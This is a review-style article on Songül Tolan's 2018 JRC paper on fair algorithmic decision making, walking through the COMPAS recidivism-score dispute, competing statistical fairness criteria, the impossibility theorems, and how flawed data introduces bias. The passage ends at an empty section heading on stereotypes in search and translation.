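# Songül Tolan's "Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making" (2018)

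## The paper, its author and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research about software that makes or informs decisions about people. Researchers ask whether such software puts some groups at an unjust disadvantage, how to measure this, and what developers should do about it. Lenders use these algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems to estimate which borrowers will default, employers use them to sort job applicants, and many American judges see scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Research grew quickly after 2012, and in 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a conference tutorial on 21 definitions of fairness.

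*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), by the economist Songül Tolan, reviews that research. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, published it in December 2018 as Digital Economy Working Paper 2018-10 (report number JRC113750). It has been on arXiv, a public server for research papers, since 15 January 2019. The paper is meant to give European policymakers scientific evidence, but nothing in it counts as a Commission policy position, according to the disclaimer at the front.

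### Tolan and HUMAINT

Tolan previously worked on the economics of work and education. The earlier papers listed on *Songuel Tolan*, an author page in the economics research index RePEc, cover partial retirement and its effect on public budgets, how people's weighing of the present against the future affects their education choices, and the health of children in rural Mexico after crop losses. Tolan then wrote a review with Bertin Martens of how artificial intelligence might affect employment, incomes and growth. The fairness paper appeared two numbers later in the same JRC series. Tolan's background in economics is most evident in the discussion of flawed data, which turns to econometrics, the statistics of economics, for remedies.

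The paper is part of HUMAINT, a JRC project in Seville on how machine intelligence affects human behaviour. The launch notice, Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, described a three-year interdisciplinary project, but the European Commission's project page, *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, updated in March 2026, presents it as a standing team at the JRC. Tolan thanks six people for comments, including Gómez, Marius Miron and Carlos Castillo, who later worked with Tolan on studies of young offenders in Catalonia.

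### What the paper covers and claims

Tolan confines the review to supervised classification, a kind of machine learning in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to derive a rule for sorting new cases into categories. Tolan's example is a school choosing among applicants for a teaching post. Good teachers improve their students' performance, but the school cannot observe that improvement when hiring, so it has to predict it from each applicant's record. Tolan excludes recommender systems and targeted advertising, although a late passage on stereotypes in image search and machine translation goes beyond this scope.

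Tolan argues that fairness in machine learning has no general solution. Each statistical criterion of fairness works in some settings but is flawed or even harmful in others. The criteria also conflict, so no single framework can satisfy them all. Tolan concludes that developers must choose among them case by case, considering the institutions involved and the consequences. The conflict is a mathematical result, but choosing case by case is Tolan's recommendation, and the mathematics doesn't determine who should choose or on what grounds.

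Tolan distinguishes bias from fairness, two ideas that people confuse in everyday speech. Bias, in the paper's usage, is a systematic deviation from a true state. A statistical estimate is biased if a systematic error keeps it from converging on the true value, however much data the analyst collects. Fairness is a normative concept about how people ought to be treated, and Tolan defines it mainly through discrimination law. A decision is fair if it does not discriminate against people for belonging to a protected group, such as a sex or a race. Bias can cause unfairness, as when a program learns from the decisions of prejudiced officials and repeats them. But removing every bias would not settle what is fair. A lender might estimate each applicant's chance of default without any systematic error, and people could still disagree about whether a group that is poorer for historical reasons should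 pay more for credit.

Tolan does not always keep to the paper's distinction between bias and unfairness. Tolan later writes that critics can call a procedure for building algorithms "biased" if it ignores the social and moral context of the decision, which is a complaint about values rather than deviation from a true state. The distinction is still useful for understanding the paper's central dispute, because the journalists who began it used "bias" for what Tolan would call unfairness.

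### Counting right and wrong predictions

That dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of re-offending, and is about which errors to count and what to divide them by. A confusion matrix compares predictions with outcomes. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method note to a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, and cover 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida.

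| | Rated low risk | Rated medium or high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again within two years | 2,681 (true negatives) | 1,282 (false positives) | 3,963 |
| Arrested again within two years | 1,216 (false negatives) | 2,035 (true positives) | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The rows give the outcome, which Tolan writes as Y, with Y = 1 for a person who re-offends. The columns give the prediction, Ŷ. The system predicts re-offending (Ŷ = 1) for anyone whose risk score, R, exceeds a threshold. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set the threshold between 4 and 5.

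Three quantities follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome: 3,251 of 7,214, or 45 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool rated as risky: 1,282 of 3,963, or 32 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool rated low: 1,216 of 3,251, or 37 percent.

Raising the threshold moves people from the right-hand column to the left. Some false positives become true negatives, but some true positives become false negatives, so with a given score, a court that reduces false alarms this way will also miss more re-offenders.

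### What ProPublica measured

Broward County adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, hoping to relieve a crowded jail. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes two people whom COMPAS scored there. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth about the same. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

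The article's main evidence is its data, since two cases cannot establish a pattern. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found that 3.75 percent were matched wrongly. To compare errors, ProPublica used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. It counted a new arrest as re-offending, but left out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. Its counts give the following results by race.

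| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated medium or high risk | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

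Black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not re-offend to have been rated medium or high risk, while white defendants who did re-offend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk. Race is not among the 137 questions behind the scores. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula includes factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret, so nobody outside the company could trace the gap to particular questions.

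### What Northpointe replied

Northpointe rejected the charge outright in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates. It argued that, on the correct statistics, the scales were equally accurate for black and white defendants and had predictive parity, meaning that the same share of people rated as risky re-offends regardless of race. The last row of the table roughly supports this, with 63 and 59 percent.

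Tolan reports the defence under a different name, calibration, which requires that people with the same score re-offend equally often in each group. This test is finer because it applies to each score separately. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) ran it on about 5,000 of the Broward defendants and found that COMPAS nearly passed at all ten scores. For instance, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants with a score of seven re-offended.

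ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants who did not re-offend and got 45 percent, compared with 23 percent for whites. Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 black defendants whom the tool flagged and got 37 percent, slightly below the 41 percent for whites. Northpointe's figure is useful to a judge who sees a defendant's rating and wants to know how often people with that rating re-offend. A defendant who will not re-offend wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway, which only ProPublica's figure gives.

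The base rate links the two results. For a rating to mean the same thing in both groups, the tool has to flag a larger share of the group with the higher re-arrest rate. Some of the people it flags will not re-offend, and these people make up a larger share of that group's non-re-offenders, who are proportionally fewer. Later proofs showed that the conflict extends beyond COMPAS.

ProPublica held that base rates could not explain everything, and offered two further arguments in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. One was a regression, a statistical model in which black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white ones to get a higher score even after adjustment for criminal history, age, sex and actual re-offending. Northpointe called the model misspecified. The adjustment for re-offending is indeed weaker than it looks, because it does not hold risk constant. It records only whether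 someone was re-arrested, whereas the score estimates the probability of re-arrest, and two people who were not re-arrested may have had quite different probabilities.

The other argument used the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to re-offend than a black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite. A likelihood ratio measures how far a rating shifts the odds of re-offending, so it has to be multiplied by the odds before the rating. For black defendants those were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, a probability of 63 percent. For white defendants, 0.65 times 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59 percent. The rating carried more information about white defendants, but those with a higher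 score were still slightly less likely to re-offend than black defendants with one.

ProPublica's main finding holds despite these objections. Northpointe complained that merging the medium and high ratings had inflated the false positives. When ProPublica counted only high ratings, the gap grew, and black defendants who did not re-offend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the newsroom had assembled its two-year sample, which put the overall re-offending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds, but it distorts the predictive values. The 63 and 59 percent that Northpointe's side relies on are therefore less reliable than the error rates.

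Neither measure settles what a court should do. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call scores fair if a score of seven meant different things for different races. They also thought the extra errors against black defendants obliged officials to look for other policies, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail, which would make a false positive less harmful. That harm can be serious. In Wisconsin, as Angwin and colleagues recount, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's COMPAS scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the term to 18 months and said Zilly would probably have got that without COMPAS. Broward County officials told ProPublica for *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that they had not changed how they used the scores.

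### Two corrections to Tolan's account

Tolan tells this story in a paragraph and gets two details wrong. Tolan gives ProPublica's false positive rates as 42 percent for black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's article has 44.9 and 23.5 percent, and its method note has 44.85 and 23.45. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated the lower pair from a smaller selection of defendants. Their piece is very probably Tolan's source, since Tolan's sentence follows theirs almost word for word, but it is missing from the bibliography. Both texts also describe black defendants as "more than twice as likely" to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica wrote "almost twice", and either pair of figures gives a ratio of about 1.9. These errors don't affect Tolan's argument, but the figures to quote for ProPublica's result are 45 and 23 percent.

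Tolan also places COMPAS in "federal US criminal justice systems", but the users Angwin and colleagues describe are Broward County, Florida, and the states of New York and Wisconsin. They do mention a study of a tool for federal probation, but say the tool was not Northpointe's. ProPublica identifies it as the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which the federal courts developed themselves. The difference matters somewhat for a European reader, because it means that separate local authorities bought COMPAS and used it for their own purposes: pretrial release in Broward County, probation and sentencing in New York, and every stage from sentencing to parole in Wisconsin.

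### How the paper is organised

Tolan uses COMPAS to motivate the subject in the introduction. In the second chapter, Tolan defines the main statistical criteria of fairness, contrasts the fair treatment of groups with that of individuals, considers whether hiding sex or race from an algorithm prevents discrimination, and ends with the trade-offs among the criteria. The third chapter covers the causes of unfairness, first in the data and then in developers' choices, as well as the harm that stereotyped search results and translations can do. In the one-page fourth chapter, Tolan suggests directions for research, including causal inference, better data and regular re-evaluation of systems in use. Tolan concludes briefly by calling for decisions that people can understand and challenge.

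## What the proofs show about fairness definitions

Tolan classifies the statistical definitions of fairness by whether they compare predictions alone, predictions with outcomes, or risk scores with outcomes. In the formulas below, A is a protected attribute with two groups, a and b, Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the prediction, and R is the risk score. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among people who meet the conditions after it.

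### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a system to classify the same share of each group as high risk:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity makes most sense when the law or an institution wants each group to get a proportionate share of a benefit. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting re-offending.

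Tolan's main objection to demographic parity is that its formula ignores Y. A court could release 70 percent of women and 70 percent of men, choosing the women by careful assessment and the men by lot. This would satisfy demographic parity, but the released men would re-offend more often, and their record would then count against other men. Tolan calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It can happen without ill will, since a court with more data on women will also predict their behaviour better. In what Tolan calls reverse tokenism, a court deliberately detains some low-risk women so that it can justify detaining men with the same risk. Tolan also objects that the criterion assumes the groups do not differ, when they often do because of their histories. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that even a perfect predictor would fail this test whenever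 base rates differ.

Conditional demographic parity compares only people with the same "legitimate" characteristics, X, such as their number of previous convictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = b)

This allows for relevant differences between the groups, but somebody has to decide what belongs in X. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the criterion imposes no constraint if every variable counts as legitimate.

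### Error-rate balance

Error-rate balance, the standard behind ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The case for equal false positive rates is clearest when a high rating brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a long sentence to everyone rated high risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not re-offend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. If a high rating adds 12 months and the false positive rates are 20 and 5 percent, non-re-offenders in the first group serve an average of 1.8 months more than those in the second.

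Tolan objects that officials can manipulate these rates, for instance by arresting more innocent people and rating them low risk. The arithmetic is right. If a tool wrongly flags 100 of 500 people who do not re-offend, arresting another 500 harmless people and rating them all low risk halves the false positive rate to 10 percent without making anyone better off. But Tolan attributes the point to the 2017 paper, which does not contain the example, and calls the problem infra-marginality, which is a different problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example in a later paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), where they imagine prosecutors starting to enforce low-level drug laws that mostly affect black people.

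A court that applies one risk threshold to everyone treats borderline cases alike, whatever their group. But error rates also depend on how many people in each group lie well above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even under the same standard. This problem is called infra-marginality. In the Broward County data, police re-arrested 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. When risks differ this much, a gap in false positive rates is not enough to show that a tool held black defendants to a stricter standard.

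### Calibration

The formula for calibration, the score-by-score test from the COMPAS dispute, is

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Without calibration, a score of seven could mean a higher risk in one group than in another, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with that score more harshly if they belonged to the higher-risk group. Tolan accepts the appeal of calibration but finds it undemanding, because it often holds by default when the data contain enough features that predict the protected attribute. Requiring it may therefore change little.

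Calibration also leaves room for deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose risk score exceeds 30 percent. In both groups, 20 percent re-offend. The official uses prior arrests to divide black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, yet the official detains only black defendants. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, was similar, except that lenders ignored information about the people they wanted to exclude. The paper found no evidence that any organisation had built risk scores like this on purpose, but carelessly omitting useful data could have the same effect.

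### Individual fairness

Individual fairness compares people rather than group averages. For any two people i and j, the distance between their predictions must not exceed the distance between their characteristics:

d(Ŷᵢ, Ŷⱼ) ≤ D(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, including members of the same group, whom the group criteria never compare with each other. But someone has to define D, the measure of similarity. Two defendants with identical records might live in areas with different amounts of policing, and the formula doesn't determine whether they are similar. Tolan notes that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the criterion in 2012, left this question open. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest treating people as similar if the best available estimates of their risk are similar. This measure is usable, but any error in estimating risk becomes an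 error in deciding who is similar.

### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova shows that predictive parity and error-rate balance conflict, with an identity that follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who have the outcome. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

A tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives

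FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. In the following example, both groups have a PPV of 75 percent and an FNR of 40 percent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Re-offend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
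| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| FPR | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Suppose a developer wants to cut the first group's false positive rate to 5 percent. If the FNR stayed the same, the tool would wrongly flag 25 people instead of 100, and its PPV for that group would rise to 300 of 325, or about 92 percent. People with a high rating would then have a different chance of re-offending depending on their group. Keeping the FNR the same would also require a more accurate tool, because raising the threshold would raise the FNR. The developer could instead keep the PPV at 75 percent, but then 25 false positives would allow only 75 true ones, and the tool would miss 425 of the 500 re-offenders. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, if necessary by setting different thresholds for different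 groups.

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Under the identity, it also disappears if a tool never flags anyone wrongly and misses the same share of re-offenders in every group, such as 40 percent. Its PPV is then 100 percent and its FPR is zero in every group.

Base rates may also respond to the system, because people may change their behaviour when the penalties change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that both criteria can then hold together, which removes the unequal error rates, but only if the system openly treats groups unequally by attaching different rewards or penalties to the same classification.

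### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among members of a group with a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is stricter than Tolan's formula, which requires only that the groups match each other.
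- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Call the average score of people without the outcome x, and that of people with it y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranged, this is

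x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, x would have to equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although that score would not distinguish one person from another. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judgement as well as software.

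Demographic parity, applied to average scores, also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. The theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes, but *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies conditions under which the conflict extends to predictions of a quantity, and others under which it does not.

### Calibration is not predictive parity

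In a footnote citing Chouldechova, Tolan gives "predictive parity" as another name for calibration. Chouldechova defines the two separately and warns that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Predictive parity compares the groups' re-offending rates among everyone above a score threshold. If most of those people score nine in one group and six in the other, the two rates will differ even though each score corresponds to the same re-offending rate in both groups.

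This affects what the theorems prove. In the example, once the first group's false positive rate has fallen to 5 percent, its 325 flagged members could get a score of 92, and the other 675, of whom 200 re-offend, a score of 30. In the second group, the 160 flagged members could get a score of 75, and the other 840, of whom 80 re-offend, a score of 10. Each score then matches, to the nearest point, the re-offending rate of the people who have it. With a threshold of 50, both groups have a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent.

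So calibrated scores can have equal error rates at a given threshold, even when base rates differ. The example violates predictive parity, with positive predictive values of 92 and 75 percent. It also violates balance in average scores, since re-offenders average about 67 in the first group and 49 in the second. The example is therefore consistent with both theorems, but Tolan's summary, that they make calibration irreconcilable with equal error rates, is too strong. The example is contrived, since each score occurs in only one group. The distinction between calibration and predictive parity does not affect the COMPAS dispute, because COMPAS came close to satisfying both.

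### The cost of fairness

Tolan also describes a conflict between fairness criteria and a decision's other aims, relying on a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They score a pretrial rule by the violent crime it prevents, minus a fixed penalty, c, for each person detained. The best rule by this measure detains everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race. If the rule must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best version generally uses a different threshold for each race.

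To estimate the size of the trade-off, they built a new risk model from data on 3,377 Broward County defendants and compared rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants. In the table, "low risk" means people the best single-threshold rule would have released.

| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who were low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
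| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold would detain black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40 percent versus 18 percent). The disparity is similar among people who did not commit a violent crime (32 percent versus 14 percent).

Tolan describes the losses in public safety as "over-proportional" but gives no figures. The estimates show that the trade-off can be substantial, but not that the single threshold is the right choice, because their measure of value ignores racial disparity. They also use arrests to measure crime.

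Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can harm both groups. In their example, the best threshold is a 25 percent risk of violent re-offending, and equalising false positive rates requires thresholds of 17 and 31 percent. They assign the lower threshold to black defendants, which must be a slip, since they argue that white defendants would face too strict a standard. Black communities would suffer because high-risk people would be released, assuming that most victims live in the same community as the offender. The argument is weaker where the harms of crime and detention fall on different people.

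### Does the conflict require a choice case by case?

Tolan's recommendation to choose fairness criteria case by case assumes that different settings call for different criteria, which does not follow from the theorems. A legislature could accept the theorems and still impose one criterion everywhere. The objections to each definition give the assumption some support, but they could equally mean that some of the definitions are wrong in every setting. Corbett-Davies and Goel take roughly this view, reading the theorems as conflicts between flawed criteria rather than limits on fairness itself.

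Hedden defends a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly the expected proportions, each room has 10 heads from 20 coins, so the base rates are equal.

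| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Yet it violates demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity. Hedden tests eleven criteria and finds that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all of them except calibration. Hedden concludes that the other ten are not necessary conditions of fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

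Room membership, unlike race, has no history and does not affect anyone's coin. Hedden concedes this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues disagree, arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). If they are right, a result about coins may not carry over to defendants, and so would not refute Tolan's premise.

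Even if Hedden is right, people would still have to judge fairness case by case, though they would be judging the decision rather than the algorithm. Hedden's argument concerns predictions, and Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision. Possible remedies include changing social conditions or setting different risk thresholds for different groups, but a court would still have to decide whether to use such thresholds.

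### How much disagreement is tolerable?

Another reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that differed between groups by no more than a set margin. With a margin of five percentage points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then tested 16 prediction tasks in five datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and American census data.

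Whether a suitable selection existed depended on the overall base rate as well as the gap between groups. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, the rural and urban base rates differed by 12 points, and suitable selections could include anywhere from 5 to 90 percent of candidates. For a Ukrainian language exam, the male and female base rates differed by only 6 points, but no suitable selection existed. The overall base rate for that exam was only 7 percent, and suitable selections are scarcer when base rates are far from 50 percent. They also tend to be scarcer for combined groups, such as black women, because dividing people into smaller groups usually widens the gaps in base rates.

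These experiments prove less than the paper's title suggests. The program had access to people's actual outcomes when it searched for suitable sets of people, so it showed that a fair selection existed but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand.

A margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. Suppose a better tool in the worked example has false positive rates of 8 and 3 percent, with the FNR still 40 percent in both groups. The PPVs are then about 88 and 83 percent, so the groups differ by at most five points on every measure, although their base rates differ by 30. Yet people in the first group who do not re-offend are more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged, which is a larger ratio than the one ProPublica objected to.

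Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that nearly satisfying their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' result, because the theorem applies as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, and five points is a large margin. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds approximate fairness possible, with a trade-off that grows with the difference in base rates. Approximation therefore weakens Tolan's claim that the criteria cannot be combined, but someone still has to decide how large a margin is acceptable and whether to measure it in points or ratios.

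### What group comparisons leave out

Some critics think the choice among criteria is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, about being treated badly however others are treated. Tolan's criteria address only the comparative kind. A tool that flagged 30 percent of defendants at random would satisfy demographic parity and error-rate balance, but every defendant it flagged would have good reason to object.

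*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, argues that parity measures compare how outcomes are distributed but do not account for structural injustice. It also argues that they treat protected attributes as fixed traits rather than products of institutions and social relations. On this view, equalising error rates could leave the causes of unequal base rates in place. Tolan partly anticipates this criticism, warning that developers who take the racial gap in re-offending as given ignore the history of racism behind it.

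In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology), Ferrara (2026) objects that the usual measures treat people as isolated cases. For example, a route planner can speed up traffic overall while steering customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. This harm comes from the pattern of recommendations rather than from an error about any one driver. Ferrara also argues that equal overall outcomes can conceal unequal treatment. A model may satisfy demographic parity because it favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, and the two effects cancel out.

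## What studies of real decisions show about bias

Most fairness criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so any fault in the records distorts the comparison. Tolan considers these criteria meaningless unless developers also understand how discrimination gets into a system.

### Missing outcomes

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant on bail commits a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges may have jailed defendants for reasons that the record omits, such as their behaviour in court, so a developer who assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record may be wrong.

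Tolan's example is a 2017 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, who used a technique called contraction. The technique requires that defendants be randomly assigned to judges, so that lenient and strict judges have similar caseloads. For example, lenient judges might release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judges' 90 committed crimes after release. They have an algorithm choose the ten it considers riskiest, as if to jail them, and compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 whom strict judges released. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it has chosen better than the strict judges.

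The comparison is fair only if lenient judges are about as good at spotting risk as strict ones. Researchers can use it to test rules stricter than the lenient judges' practice, but not more lenient ones, because nobody knows how the people whom even lenient judges jail would have behaved if released.

### Wrong outcomes

Measurement error arises when the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one. Courts want to predict crime, but their data only shows arrests. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a tool trained on this data will rate them as riskier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent offences in their Broward County analysis because arrests for violence seem to track actual offending more closely.

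Measurement error can also make a group's risk look too low. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer described in 2017 how a model trained on hospital visits predicts recorded strokes rather than all strokes. People who cannot afford health insurance are less likely to go to hospital, so the model will underestimate their risk. A clinic relying on it could then deny them preventive care.

The only remedy Tolan found in the literature was better measurement. Tolan also lists measurement error as a cause of unrepresentative samples, but the two problems are separate because data on an entire population can still record the wrong outcome.

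### Missing people

Sample bias means the data do not represent the people the system will affect. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove over them, and officials used its signals to decide where to make repairs. Kate Crawford warned in 2013, without measuring the gap, that many people in poorer neighbourhoods might not be able to afford a smartphone, so the app could miss their potholes.

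Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou studied a harder case in 2018, using data on police stop-and-frisk searches. They showed that adjusting a tool for fairness can fail if the police were biased in choosing whom to stop. In the following invented example, the tool treats innocent people in both groups identically. The police stop everyone the tool would flag, as well as many other people, especially in group A.

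| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people whom the tool would flag | 100 | 100 |
| Innocent people whom the police stop | 500 | 200 |
| False positive rate in the police data | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| False positive rate in the whole population | 10% | 10% |

In the police data, the tool seems to favour group A. To equalise the false positive rates in this data at 50 percent, a developer would have to flag 250 innocent people in group A instead of 100. Group A's actual false positive rate would rise to at least 25 percent, while group B's would stay at 10 percent. The adjustment would harm group A, which the police already stopped too often.

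### Choices in development

Even with accurate and complete data, developers must still choose which features to include, which outcome to predict and which fairness criterion to apply. Tolan uses the computer scientist Ben Green's phrase "silent normative assumptions" for the value judgements hidden in such technical steps. In the Broward County samples, for example, police re-arrested black defendants at about 1.3 times the white rate for any offence, but at 1.75 times for violent offences. The choice between these outcomes therefore determines how large a racial gap the tool will learn.

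A tool may also predict only one of the things that matter, a problem that Kleinberg and his co-authors on the bail study called omitted payoff bias. COMPAS estimates the risk of re-offending, but a judge may also want to deter other people, rehabilitate the offender, impose a proportionate punishment and limit the cost to society. A court that relied on the score alone would narrow the purpose of sentencing, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

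Decisions also change the people they affect, which Tolan calls feedback. Someone who gets a business loan may succeed and improve their credit score, while someone lenders keep refusing has little chance to do so. Lydia Liu and four co-authors modelled this in 2018 and found that a fairness rule can hurt the group it is meant to help. If repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, lending raises a group's average score only when more than two-thirds of its borrowers repay. A lender that approves riskier applicants to equalise approval rates between groups could therefore lower the average score of the group it meant to help. The model covers only one round of lending, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how real credit scores respond.

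### Stereotypes in search results and translations

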